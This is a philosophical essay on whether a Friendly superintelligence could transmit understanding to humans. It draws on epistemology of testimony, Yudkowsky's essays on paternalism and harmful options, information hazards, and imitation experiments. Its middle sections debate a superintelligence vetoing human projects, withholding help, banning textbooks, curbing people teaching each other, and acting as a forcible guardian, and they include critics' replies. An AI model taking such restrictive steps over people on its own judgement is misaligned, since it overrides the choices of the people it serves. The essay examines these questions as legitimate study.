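# Whether a Friendly AI could pass its understanding to humans, and the limits of transferring knowledge between unequal minds

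## What it means to pass understanding to another mind

People learn most of what they know from what others tell them. Understanding, the grasp of why something is so, is harder to pass on, and philosophers disagree about whether telling can do it at all. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, usually discuss the question using cases of a teacher and a pupil or an expert and a layperson. An artificial superintelligence, a mind much more capable than any human in nearly every field, would be a more extreme case. It might use reasoning that people cannot follow to reach conclusions that matter a great deal to them.

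Suppose that engineers propose a new device, and a superintelligence they have good grounds to trust tells them that they must not build it. Its full argument has 10,000 steps. At a minute per step, a person could read it in about 167 hours, or roughly a month of working days. But many steps rest on concepts no human has, and nobody can hold enough of the other steps in mind at once to see why the conclusion follows. A year later, one of the engineers redesigns the device to run at a tenth of the power and wants to know whether the objection still holds.

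The least the superintelligence can give the engineers is a verdict that they should not build it. If they obey, they are deferring, which means accepting a conclusion because of who gives it, without understanding the reasons. They cannot judge the redesign themselves, so they have to ask again.

The superintelligence could add a certificate, which is evidence that lets people check that a claim is true without understanding why. It might write out all 10,000 steps of its reasoning in a formal language, so that a short program could check that each step follows from the earlier ones. The engineers would then no longer have to trust the reasoning, but they would still have to judge whether the premises describe their device, which is hard if the premises use concepts they lack. The certificate would also cover only the original design.

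An explanation gives reasons that the recipient can follow with the mind it already has. Here the explanation would have to be shortened, perhaps to thirty steps of ordinary physics, with analogies replacing the rest. Engineers who followed it might work out that lower power removes one danger but leaves another. How far they should rely on that conclusion depends on what the shortened explanation omits, which they would find hard to judge.

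Or the superintelligence could offer a mental upgrade, a direct change to a brain or mind that lets it do or understand things it could not before. Upgraded engineers could go through the full argument and decide about the redesign themselves. But they would no longer be quite the same people who asked for the reasons, and whoever designed the upgrade could have decided what the engineers would find convincing.

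The example assumes that the AI has good intentions. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, even if the systems go far beyond the human level. The term describes outward behaviour and leaves the internal design open, but Yudkowsky ruled out solutions that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. His informal summary of the goal includes eliminating involuntary "pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Two of these aims conflict in the device example, because simply stopping the engineers would coerce them, while standing back would leave them to act in ignorance.

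A Friendly AI would want to share its understanding, but its friendliness would not close the capability gap, the difference in what two minds can work out for themselves. Such gaps already exist in some areas. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits AI systems with superhuman abilities in particular parts of science, such as keeping track of probabilities over very large sets of hypotheses, while human scientists remain ahead in flexibility, tacit experimental skill and seeing which questions are important. Humans and current AI systems therefore still have things to explain to each other, whereas a superintelligence would do nearly all the explaining.

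### Knowing that, knowing how, understanding why

Suppose a road bridge fell during a flood because the water washed away the gravel under its middle pier. Newspaper readers can know *that* the bridge fell and that the flood caused it. A bridge inspector knows *how* to measure the depth of a riverbed with a weighted line, but may not be able to say much about why gravel moves. Understanding *why* the bridge fell seems to be different from both kinds of knowledge.

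Ordinary wording is a poor guide to these differences. Allan Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, points out that saying someone "knows how" turbines generate electricity doesn't credit them with a practical skill. He also doubts that ordinary speech separates knowing why from understanding why. A man who has heard that faulty wiring burned down his house, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, might say that he knows the cause but doesn't really know why the house burned. He might just as naturally say that he understands why it burned but doesn't get how the fire started. The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that most people hear nothing odd in "you know why but you don't understand why", a claim Hazlett would like to see tested.

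Hills has nevertheless supplied the most usable account of the difference. In "Understanding Why" (2016) she ties understanding to six abilities, and Kenneth Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes the list in full. Applied to the bridge, it requires that a person can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why the bridge fell;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude, from the news that the gravel has gone from under the pier, that the bridge will fall or probably will;
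4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for instance when a dredger digs close to the pier of another bridge;
5. give the right reason on hearing that the bridge fell;
6. give the right reason when something similar happens elsewhere, such as a harbour wall that starts to lean after a storm.

Understanding, in the sense that matters for the engineers' redesign, is a grasp of why something is so, which a person shows by using it correctly in new cases without help. Someone who has learned the reason by rote can give it for this one bridge but can't apply it to the dredger or the harbour wall.

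Hazlett objects that such abilities are effects of understanding, not part of it. For example, someone can predict what a climate policy would do because she understands why the climate is warming. He may be right, and that would matter to a theory of what understanding is. It matters less for detecting understanding, since the abilities are the evidence for it on either view.

### Whether telling can do it

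Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can give understanding to someone else. She thinks a good teacher can at most create the conditions in which understanding tends to arise and hope that the pupil reaches it. Hills likewise thinks that being told something is usually a poor way to come to understand it. Both argue that a hearer can adopt a belief from someone else but has to see the connections between beliefs for herself. Federica Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, compares this to swimming. A person can sit by the pool, listen to advice on backstroke and believe all of it, and still be unable to swim. In the standard example, Duncan Pritchard imagines telling his young son that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy then knows the correct cause but cannot do anything with that knowledge.

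Boyd replies that philosophers have drawn their conclusion from hard cases. Someone who is told to play Pong, a very simple early video game, by moving the paddle to hit the square fully understands how to play as soon as she understands the sentence. The new information fits connections she made long ago. Boyd calls this "easy" understanding, and adds that what is easy can depend on the hearer. An experienced boxer who has only fought right-handers can learn how to beat a left-hander from one remark about which hand to counter, but a novice would still have a lot to work out. Boyd accepts that difficult understanding, such as understanding quantum mechanics as a whole, presumably cannot always pass from one person to another in this way.

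Hazlett adds that taking someone's word is often hard work too, because the hearer needs the right concepts, has to interpret what the speaker means and must judge whether the speaker is reliable. Abilities do not always need practice, either. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches cooks to judge meat by touching a finger to the thumb and feeling how firm the muscle below the thumb becomes. The muscle feels like rare meat when the index finger touches the thumb, and like well-done meat when the little finger does. A cook who hears this can use it to judge meat the first time.

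The example of the fallen bridge supports both sides in part. A six-year-old who hears that it fell because of "scour", the engineers' word for moving water carrying off a riverbed, can only repeat the word. An adult who hears that the flood washed away the gravel under the middle pier gets most of Hills's list at once, including the dredger, because she has known since childhood what happens to an object when the ground under it goes. Boyd is right about her. But suppose that silt filled the hole as the flood fell, and that an inspector who found a level riverbed a week later declared the next bridge along safe. The adult may well miss his mistake, because the sentence she heard did not tell her that fresh silt carries far less weight than packed gravel. One more sentence would correct this, and a bridge needs fairly few such additions.

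Malfatti offers an explanation of why the same words can bring understanding to one hearer and not to another. She pictures a person's beliefs as a web. A fact makes no sense to someone when they cannot derive it from the rest of their web, when it contradicts the rest, or when it is unconnected to anything else there. They come to understand it when they have rearranged the web so that the fact fits. Understanding is usually harder to get from other people than belief, because a person can add a belief without changing much else, while understanding requires changes across much of the web.

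Her most telling example, taken from Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers, has an angel appear to Isaac Newton in a dream and tell him that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton, a religious man, believes this at once but gains nothing from it, because he lacks the mathematics to use the idea and because it contradicts physics that he has very good reason to accept. This is the closest case in the debate to the superintelligence and its 10,000 steps. The source is as reliable as could be, and the listener is one of the ablest people who ever lived, yet he still can't use the truth he has been told.

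Malfatti thinks good tellers are sensitive to what their hearers already believe and adjust their words to it. A superintelligence might be far better at this than any human teacher, so the capability gap is not purely an obstacle. But an explanation that fits what the hearer believes can still be false, as another of Malfatti's cases shows. A beginner in astronomy wonders why some planets seem to move backwards across the sky, and someone tells her that they travel on small circles mounted on larger ones. This false answer fits the little she knows, and her puzzlement goes away. Malfatti suggests checking whether a person's beliefs go on serving her well in the world and whether they agree with those of experts and peers. Neither check is much use to the engineers, because they cannot observe what the device does without building it and no human experts have worked through the argument.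 A well-meant simplification could leave them feeling that they understand when they understand very little.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as taking someone's word. According to Hazlett, a hearer who does so will drop the belief if the speaker proves unreliable, may send anyone who asks for evidence back to the speaker, and may blame the speaker if the belief turns out to be wrong. He argues that understanding sometimes has all of these features, and so can come by testimony in the full sense. That seems a fair answer to Zagzebski, but understanding gained this way is only as good as the speaker's credibility, so the engineers could not use it to check the superintelligence. To do that, they would need to be persuaded by the arguments themselves, which Hazlett does not count as testimony.

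The arguments against transmitting understanding now look weaker than they once did. Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, examines three of them, based on the extra effort that understanding takes, the kind of trust involved and the need to grasp connections. She finds that all three can be resisted, though this does not show that understanding is transmitted. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, claim that it can be, under conditions that differ significantly from those for knowledge. The optimists seem to be right about easy cases, but this is of limited help to the engineers. Boyd's experts can pass understanding to each other in a sentence only because they share training, which two minds separated by a capability gap do not. More study might supply what is missing, unless the argument needs concepts that a human mind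 cannot form, a condition that philosophers call cognitive closure.

### Michie's criterion

Researchers can partly measure whether an explanation has worked. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, set out three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it can also state what it has learned in symbolic form, such as written rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires the program to teach a human what it has learned, so that the human performs better than someone who studied the same data alone.

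The comparison with people who had only the data matters because people can learn from examples without a teacher. A test might give two groups the records of 200 bridges, some of which fell, and give one group the program's explanation as well. Both groups would then judge fifty bridges they hadn't seen before, without the program's help. If the group with the explanation did no better, the test would give no evidence that the program had taught them anything, even if its predictions were good and its rules were readable. Experimenters have since run similar tests, and the pupils have included chess grandmasters.

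A group could pass the test by following a rule without knowing why it holds. If the group had learned to "distrust piers that stand on gravel", it would do well on most rivers but go wrong at the first pier whose foundations reach down through the gravel to rock. The new cases therefore need to include some where the rule and the real reason give different answers, and it also helps to ask people for their reasons.

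The engineers' understanding of the forbidden device is harder to test, because they decide whether to build it only once and, if they obey, never learn what would have happened. They could still practise predicting the behaviour of smaller devices for which records already exist. If the superintelligence's explanation did not help them predict that behaviour better than colleagues who had seen only some of the records, they would have little reason to trust their judgement about the low-power redesign.

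## A benevolent superintelligence and the offer of dangerous powers

The superintelligence in the device example refuses the engineers something, but Yudkowsky once thought that a benevolent AI should more or less give people whatever they ask for. His short essays *Devil's Offers* and *Harmful Options*, both published in December 2008, explain why he changed his mind.

### A society that permits everything peaceful

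*Devil's Offers* starts with a scene from John C. Wright's science-fiction novel *The Golden Age*. Phaethon is about to take the tests that will make him a legal adult, and his father Helion warns him that he will command the powers of the Sophotechs, the society's superintelligent machines, while keeping his human passions. He may want to cut the weaknesses out of his mind by abrupt surgery or to indulge them, and the society will help him do either. Its first law permits every peaceful activity, so people may harm themselves as long as they harm nobody else.

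Phaethon answers that an adult who is free to succeed must also be free to make mistakes. Helion finds "mistake" too weak a word, because in one rash moment a man can delete his own memory, judgement or free will, and nobody may then cure him without his consent. Unlike most mistakes, which people can regret and learn from, a bad edit to the mind can remove the faculty they would need to notice the error.

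Yudkowsky calls this the great flaw in an otherwise shining utopia. A superintelligence might resist every temptation for its whole life, but a human would have to be stern at every moment for centuries. Even people strong enough to do this might not want to live that way. The Sophotechs make this worse, because people with only their own abilities would be in much less danger from themselves.

He admits that in his "foolish youth" he wanted something very like this world. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives some of the background. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which defended technology against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up seeing scientists and engineers as the good side and regulators as part of the bad side. In 2008 he still thought history partly supported this view. He cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the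 United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones.

One reader, wumpus, objected that this estimate seems to ignore the quack medicines that nobody tries to sell because a regulator exists. Another, Emiya, pointed out that an unsafe steam engine in the 1800s might have killed dozens of people at worst, so the old record is a poor guide to technologies that can destroy far more. Both objections seem right, but the estimate still shows that refusals can kill people too, and a superintelligence that forbade the engineers' device would have to weigh the good it might have done.

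Yudkowsky admits that he had been less afraid of a paternalistic superintelligence than of what people would say if he defended one, so he assured them that it would respect their decisions, and came to believe it. He has since changed his mind, and now points to the psychology of heuristics and biases, which studies the shortcuts people use in thinking and the predictable errors that result. He takes it to show that human choice is fragile and that people misjudge the flaws in their own decisions. He knows a man who drives across the country because flying scares him. Being at the wheel comforts him, although flying the same distance would be much safer.

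Yudkowsky thinks people have good reason to distrust governments, because officials are as foolish as everyone else, have less to lose from their errors and are easily corrupted by power. But he expects people to extend this distrust to a superintelligence that has none of these faults and shares most of their interests. He adds that nobody should trust every agent that claims to be trustworthy. His argument therefore helps only people who already know that the AI is friendly. The engineers have good grounds to think so only because the example stipulates that they do.

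### Options that do harm without being taken

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky accepts that an extra option can never hurt an ideal reasoner who knows what each option is worth. If her best present option is worth 10 to her and someone adds another worth 4, she can ignore it and still have 10. He then lists ways in which this argument fails for everyone else. One is that comparing options takes effort. Anyone could write an unbeatable chess program in a single line of code if its only legal move were the winning one, because the program would have nothing to compare.

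Another concerns regret. Yudkowsky reports that losses hurt people about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please them, so a diner who chooses one of fourteen desserts may dwell on the thirteen she gave up. This is close to the thesis of Barry Schwartz's *The Paradox of Choice*, which Yudkowsky says he had not read. It may be wrong, as a later commenter linked to research, reported by the economist Tyler Cowen, that found no significant effect of this kind.

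His better argument uses an imaginary computer game in which a side corridor, always visible, leads past every enemy to the end of the level and gives players all the rewards on the way. Even players who never took it would enjoy the game less. One reader recognised the feeling from *Skyrim*, which lets players lower the difficulty at any time, because he was tempted to do so after every hard battle. Scientists who lived with a superintelligence that would answer any question might feel the same about spending ten years on a problem, knowing they could have had the solution on the first day.

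A sufficiently capable agent would know in advance what people will choose, so Yudkowsky ends the essay by asking whether it is benevolent to offer someone a choice that they will certainly get wrong. He leaves the question open, since taking away every choice would not help anyone either. A commenter whom he addresses as Robin, probably the economist Robin Hanson, asked who could be trusted to remove other people's choices. Yudkowsky replied that people can't settle this by saying when their own judgement is reliable, because they would be relying on that same judgement.

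Yudkowsky added that adults are very rarely justified in taking choices away from other adults who have not chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents, who know far more than their children, have strong motives to care for them and can draw on humanity's long experience of raising children. Even parents leave their children free to make some mistakes. A Friendly AI would know more and would care, but nobody has any experience of living under one. He said the comparison with parents might not hold for minds beyond the human level.

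### Earning a power by one's own science

In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky proposes that the superintelligence should hold back its help. Suppose a woman wants to edit her own brain. In Wright's world, she can ask a Sophotech to do it. In Yudkowsky's preferred world, nobody sells her the edit or the surgical kit, or tells her where the brain's pleasure centres are, so she has to study neuroscience until she can do it herself.

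The more dangerous the power, the less help she gets. For some powers she would have to do her own engineering, and for the worst she would also have to do the science. Yudkowsky suggests that in these cases a singleton, meaning a single authority with no rivals, might be justified in banning standard textbooks in certain fields. She would then have to make the discoveries herself, rejecting her own stupid hypotheses and struggling with her own overconfidence. He hopes that by the time people are clever enough to do the dangerous thing, they will also be clever enough to refrain. They would also experience the joy of a major discovery.

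Yudkowsky compares this to gravity, which nobody calls a tyrant for keeping people out of space. Anyone who works and studies hard enough can build a spaceship, and the world would be more dangerous if a six-year-old could build one in an hour with string and cardboard. He treats withholding help as much milder than stopping people from using powers they have gained on their own. But the engineers in the device example already have a design, so they could still build the device if the superintelligence only withheld help.

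Robin Hanson objected that being able to recreate a power from scratch is not a particularly strong sign that someone will use it well. Suppose that 500 people in a group of 1,000 would use a power carefully and 500 recklessly, and that 20 of the careful ones and 10 of the reckless ones manage to recreate it. The rule cuts the number of reckless users from 500 to 10, but a lottery that gave the power to 30 people at random would cut it to about 15. Nearly all of the safety therefore comes from the power being rare, rather than from any link between skill and judgement. Having only 10 reckless users is a great improvement if each can ruin only his own life, but it is still far too many if the power endangers everyone.

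Another commenter defended the rule, arguing that Yudkowsky must have picked a weak test on purpose. An AI could block every bad choice, but people would then lose the feeling of free will, so the rule might be a compromise between danger and freedom. This defence is reasonable where people risk only themselves. Hanson also complained that the essay strengthened the image of "a God to rule us all". He added that if Yudkowsky's intuitions were to guide the AI's design, everyone else had reason to worry about them. Yudkowsky said he was offering his guesses about a good future partly to counter the image of a ruling God.

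The textbook ban drew the most protest. One reader hoped a Friendly AI would overrule Yudkowsky by following coherent extrapolated volition, his own idea that such an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more. A commenter called Cameron argued that if nobody may read how to do a dangerous thing safely, everybody has to learn by trial and error and repeat mistakes that have already killed others. He drily asked for at least the casualty statistics on the forbidden subjects, perhaps plotted against IQ and time spent on background research.

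Yudkowsky conceded that this was "a fair enough comment". He said he was used to artificial intelligence, where naive researchers failed completely and hurt nobody, and where people had to get quite far before they could do any damage. He wanted a lock that people could open only once they knew how dangerous the contents were. He thought that requiring people to make an AI might be too weak a lock, but that requiring them to make one without help on a 100 MHz computer with 1 GB of memory would probably be enough.

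This reply means the rule is safe only in fields where beginners fail harmlessly and people can do harm only after they understand the subject. Brain surgery doesn't qualify, since a beginner can do terrible damage on the first day. Another commenter added that knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to debug it, so even successful students might not be able to repair what they had done to themselves.

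People can also teach these powers to each other. Once one woman has worked out how to edit her brain, she can teach ten friends in a fraction of the time, and they will have the power without the years of work that were supposed to give them judgement. Yudkowsky notices this, and places selling such powers, or banning their transfer from one mind to another, somewhere between withholding a gift and restraining people from using their own abilities. But to make his rule work, the superintelligence would have to stop humans from teaching each other, which is a much larger intrusion than declining to answer questions.

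### A guardian appointed in advance

The economist James D. Miller pointed out that Wright's novel already contains a remedy. Its citizens can sign a Werewolf Contract, which appoints someone to protect them, by force if necessary, from addictions and harmful changes to their own minds. A person who has signed one cannot ruin himself in a moment of weakness. Hanson agreed, and added that a single decision is enough to protect against all later weakness.

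Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a future one, and whether a Christian, for example, could sign a contract letting the Church convert him back if he lost his faith. If such contracts are unenforceable, somebody has already decided which states of mind are bad and might as well forbid them directly. Phaethon's pride also keeps him from signing. Yudkowsky thinks many people are at least that foolish, and that it would be cruel to let them suffer something worse than death for it.

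Miller answered that his rationality varies from hour to hour. Over a long enough life, he will almost certainly have an hour when he thinks much less clearly than he does today, and his present self is the better judge of what he should do then. He preferred a guardian to a list of forbidden states because nobody can predict which combinations of mind and circumstances will be bad, but a guardian can examine the actual case. He granted that if most people alive today were put in Wright's world, many would do themselves great harm, and that he would want the Sophotechs to be somewhat paternalistic there.

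His argument is strong against temporary lapses, but the engineers will understand the 10,000 steps no better tomorrow. They could still appoint the superintelligence as their guardian, and they would then have agreed to its veto. But they would still be deferring to it, only earlier, and they would be relying on the AI's record rather than on anything they knew about the device. The contract also wouldn't bind a rival team that declined to sign. This hardly matters for brain edits, but it could be decisive for a device that harms other people.

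### Explaining a danger without creating it

A commenter called Psy-Kosh imagined a gentler kind of refusal. He asks the AI to make him less aggressive. It declines, because in his particular mind aggression is bound up with ambition and he is already more passive than he would like to be, and it then suggests a subtler change that would give him what he was after. He has learned something about himself and can use it the next time he wants an edit. (He also noticed that if mastering neuroscience takes a better brain, people would need an upgrade before they could judge an upgrade.)

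Yudkowsky was wary of any "No" that people may ignore. Some of them will try the modification for a while, believing they can always go back, and will not survive it. A safe explanation would have to show them why a trial run is not a real trial when it changes the person judging the results.

A good explanation can also be dangerous. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a guide to his classification on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known.

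Even a verdict given without reasons can be an attention hazard. Suppose that the engineers have 1,000 candidate designs and don't know which of them would do anything. If the superintelligence forbids exactly one, it reveals which design is powerful. It could instead forbid 50 designs and say that one of them is dangerous. Anyone looking for the dangerous one would still have 50 to try, but the engineers would lose 49 harmless designs.

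Explaining the reasons for a verdict reveals more than the verdict alone, because people can apply those reasons to new cases, including harmful ones. An adult who understands why the bridge fell can warn a dredger away from the next pier, but the same explanation would show a saboteur where to dig, though he would still need a dredger. Similarly, everyone knows that a large asteroid could devastate the Earth, but nobody has the means to aim one. Explaining a danger therefore helps an attacker little when the hard part is getting materials or practised skill, but a great deal when he lacks only the idea.

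It also matters whether the danger lies in what a device does or in how it works. If the engineers' device could open any lock from across the street, the superintelligence could describe the burglaries that would follow without explaining how the device worked. The engineers would have to trust that the device could do this, but they could decide for themselves that they did not want it to exist.

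The low-power redesign is harder. To judge it, the engineers need to know which feature of the device causes the harm and at what power the harm begins. Anyone who knows that also knows how to set the device to cause harm. More generally, a person who can reliably tell dangerous designs from harmless ones can find a dangerous one by checking many designs. If one design in a hundred is dangerous, this takes about a hundred checks on average, or less than two hours at a minute each. If only one in a trillion is, it takes nearly two million years, unless something else narrows the search. Variants of a device already known to be dangerous are probably much closer to the first case. The engineers could hardly learn to judge their own redesigns without learning most of what they would need to build the harmful version.

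The superintelligence might tell a few people it had reason to trust, and everyone else would then defer to them, or it might tell nobody. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a full explanation would itself count as dangerous help, because it would let the engineers skip the years of science that were supposed to make them careful. According to the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry, how far to suppress harmful knowledge depends partly on the likely effects of suppression and partly on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself and whether restricting liberty is wrong. A superintelligence would presumably be much better than the engineers at predicting the effects of secrecy, but they could still argue with it about the value of knowledge and liberty without following any of the 10,000 steps.

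## A parent who wants to give a child a finished skill

The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's rule about dangerous powers as a compromise also asked why parents in "Devil's Offers" would still have children who are prone to bad choices. Its characters live long after the arrival of superintelligent machines, so their parents could presumably have designed their minds. The commenter could understand a reluctance to "fix" existing people by force, but could not see why a person made from scratch would be more valuable with a tendency to choose wrongly.

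Suppose a woman has fished through the ice of one lake for forty winters and can tell at a glance whether it will bear her weight. She learned this slowly, and two of her friends drowned while learning it. She would like her daughter to be born with the finished judgement as a mental module, a part of a mind that does one job, such as recognising faces or weighing a kind of risk.

This ought to be easier than the superintelligence's problem, because mother and daughter have the same kind of brain and the gap between them will close as the daughter grows up. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky calls the relationship between parents and children the closest thing in human experience to care across a substantial gap in intelligence.

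### What parents can pass on now

The mother's genes give her daughter eyes, a memory and a readiness to learn from a fright. They don't carry what the mother learned over forty winters on the ice, because that learning changed the connections in her brain but not the genes in her egg cells. She therefore has to teach it, and teaching depends more on inherited machinery than it seems to.

Yudkowsky makes this point in "Detached Lever Fallacy", a July 2008 essay named after a television plot he had only heard about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain decides that a lever on its bridge gives it this ability and takes the lever back to his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks words work like levers. Someone who reads "apple" draws on a brain that has seen, held, sliced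 and eaten apples, and the five letters contain none of that. People overlook this machinery because, unlike the words, it is always there.

People can misjudge upbringing in the same way. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and respond by growing fur. Onlookers see only that cold animals grow fur, and they credit the cold. Learning also depends on inborn machinery, which is why sending a lizard to college would not educate it. Children do more than absorb what surrounds them. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of half-formed languages go on to speak a true language, with a grammar that the adults did not supply.

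One reader objected that a general ability can be simpler than a narrow one. An animal that could multiply 7 by 8 and 432 by 8,902 but not 6 by 13 would probably need more complicated genes than one that could multiply any two numbers. This seems right, and a general talent for learning about risks might likewise be easier to build into a child than a long list of verdicts on particular risks. It would also cover dangers the mother never met.

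Yudkowsky argued mainly against the idea that an AI could be made kind by raising it in a loving family. He pictured programmers writing out a child's emotional responses line by line. That part of the essay is now dated, because language models learn a great deal from human text without anyone programming it into them. But his basic point still holds, because engineers had to build the machinery that lets the models learn.

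When the mother tells her daughter that a patch of ice is rotten, a few words are enough because the girl has a similar brain, has felt cold water and can see the patch. If a superintelligence used a word for a concept no human has, the word would evoke little or nothing in a human listener, as when the angel told Newton about curved space-time. To give her daughter the finished module, the mother would also have to install the machinery it depends on.

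### Holding a conclusion and being able to rebuild it

Suppose the parent manages to give her daughter the finished skill. At six, the girl looks at a grey patch of ice and rightly refuses to step on it, but she cannot say why.

In *Truly Part Of You* (November 2007), Yudkowsky proposes a test for beliefs of this kind. He asks people to imagine that one of their own beliefs has vanished and to consider whether they could produce it again. A person who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so would have to go back and ask the physicist. Yudkowsky compares this to an earlier test by Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who made fun of programs that stored "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two labels. McDermott suggested renaming one label G1073 and checking whether the programmer still admired the system. Yudkowsky observes that if someone deletes the meaningful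 English names, they don't grow back.

The test gets harder as more knowledge is deleted. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he forgot every proof of it. If he forgot the theorem as well, he thinks he could still work out the length of the longest side of a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4, provided someone told him it was possible. He is less confident that he would have invented the idea of proof.

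The essay also shows why this ability matters. A shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who thinks the bucket is magic can use it for years, but he will not know what to do if he drops in an extra pebble by accident. He will also miss chances to improve the system. If he finds a plant that drops a seed whenever a bird passes, it won't occur to him that such a plant could do some of the counting.

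The test suits only beliefs that follow from other beliefs. In *[SEQ RERUN] Truly Part Of You*, a later discussion of the essay, a reader called Logos01 pointed out that nobody could derive his given name from a model of the world, whereas people can work out that the heavier of two objects moving at the same speed has more kinetic energy. It can also be hard to tell whether someone has rebuilt an idea or remembered it. One parent, asked by a daughter how to solve a polynomial equation, started from scratch and arrived at the quadratic formula, but could not tell how much faint memories had helped.

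Unlike the apprentice, the girl on the ice might have everything needed to reconstruct her judgements inside her own head, because her module could contain a complete working model of ice, water and weight. But she would have no access to that model, just as people recognise faces without knowing how, so in effect she would be deferring to a part of her own brain. She could judge new patches of ice correctly, which is part of what Hills requires for understanding, but she could not explain her judgements or teach them to a friend born without the module.

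That need not be a bad thing. Few people understand how their eyesight works, but they have good reason to trust it because they constantly check it against touch and experience. The engineers with the forbidden device might prefer such a module to a verdict. If the superintelligence gave them a reliable sense of dread about dangerous devices, they could judge the low-power redesign without asking again. But they still couldn't explain why a device was dangerous, and they could use the same sense to search for a dangerous design.

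Some years earlier, Eugen Leitl had objected on the Extropians mailing list that an AI that learned its ethics from its makers and then enforced them would freeze one group's consensus and bring stagnation. In his reply, *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Yudkowsky (2002) said that the AI should examine its programmers' outputs, work out the process that produced them and absorb that process instead of the outputs, leaving out anything peculiar to those programmers. The process is a better thing to pass on because a learner who has it can keep improving the conclusions, even after the teacher has gone.

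Working out the process is often hard, though. Suppose the daughter has no module and watches her mother for twenty mornings. Her mother crosses the lake on twelve of them and refuses on the other eight, each of which follows a day of rain. The girl concludes that rain makes ice unsafe. Her mother's real reason is that the ice has turned white, as it does when wet snow freezes on top of it, and white ice is weaker than clear ice. Both rules fit all twenty mornings. They would give different answers if, for example, lake water came up through a crack, soaked the snow and froze without any rain. If the girl sees no such morning, she will learn the wrong rule. Yudkowsky was thinking of a learner that would eventually become far more capable than its teachers. People learning from a superintelligence would have the opposite problem, because they would have to reconstruct a process too large for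 them to hold in mind.

### Copying without knowing why

Young children often copy what a teacher does without working out the reasons. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared children aged three and four with 12 wild-born chimpanzees, aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda. A human demonstrator hit a bolt on top of a puzzle box three times, removed it and pushed a rod into the hole underneath, where the rod hit a barrier and had no effect. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out a reward. One box was opaque, and an otherwise identical one was clear, so a watcher could see the barrier stop the rod.

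Each chimpanzee saw three demonstrations before its first try and one more before each of its next two. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, it repeated the procedure with the other box. Some started with the opaque box and some with the clear one, so the order could not explain the results. The chimpanzees copied all the steps, including the useless ones, with the opaque box, but ignored the useless steps and went for the reward when the box was clear. The children copied the useless steps with both boxes, even though this was less efficient.

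Twelve chimpanzees are a small sample, and the contrast between the species may be less sharp than it looks. A later review, *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, questions the older view that children copy actions while chimpanzees copy only results, because chimpanzees in later experiments also copied local traditions. Horner and Whiten suggested that children may be more responsive to cultural conventions. Copying everything is also sensible for a child surrounded by tools whose workings she can't see, since she wastes only a few taps on a bolt but could ruin the result by leaving out a step with a hidden purpose.

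Showing a child mistakes as well as successes may not help her much. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning from other’s mistakes?*, used a tube containing a trap that could catch the reward. Chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children who watched someone make errors as well as succeed did no better than those who saw only successes. Two of the six chimpanzees worked out how to avoid the trap, but showed no sign of understanding the causes involved.

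Copying can even improve a technology without improving people's understanding of it. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each weight had 12 possible positions, giving 20,736 combinations. The students worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five tries and passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next person in the chain.

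The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the time from about 29 seconds to about 25. The best possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains achieved over 70 percent of the possible gain. After their tries, the students also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. The first people in the chains scored 4.60 out of 10 on average, and the last scored 4.47. Guessing would have given about 3.3.

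The students had two principles to discover. A wheel turns faster when its weights are close to the axle, but it starts better when the top and right-hand weights are further out, so the best wheel is a compromise. In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate and understanding barely changed, although the last people in these chains did slightly better than those without a theory. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received only the first principle, 17 only the second, six both and 18 neither.

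Students who inherited one principle did better on questions about it and worse on questions about the other. The researchers think the theory limited what they tried. Students told to keep the weights close to the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they never saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. In the chains without theories, students who happened to build only one kind of wheel had the same uneven understanding.

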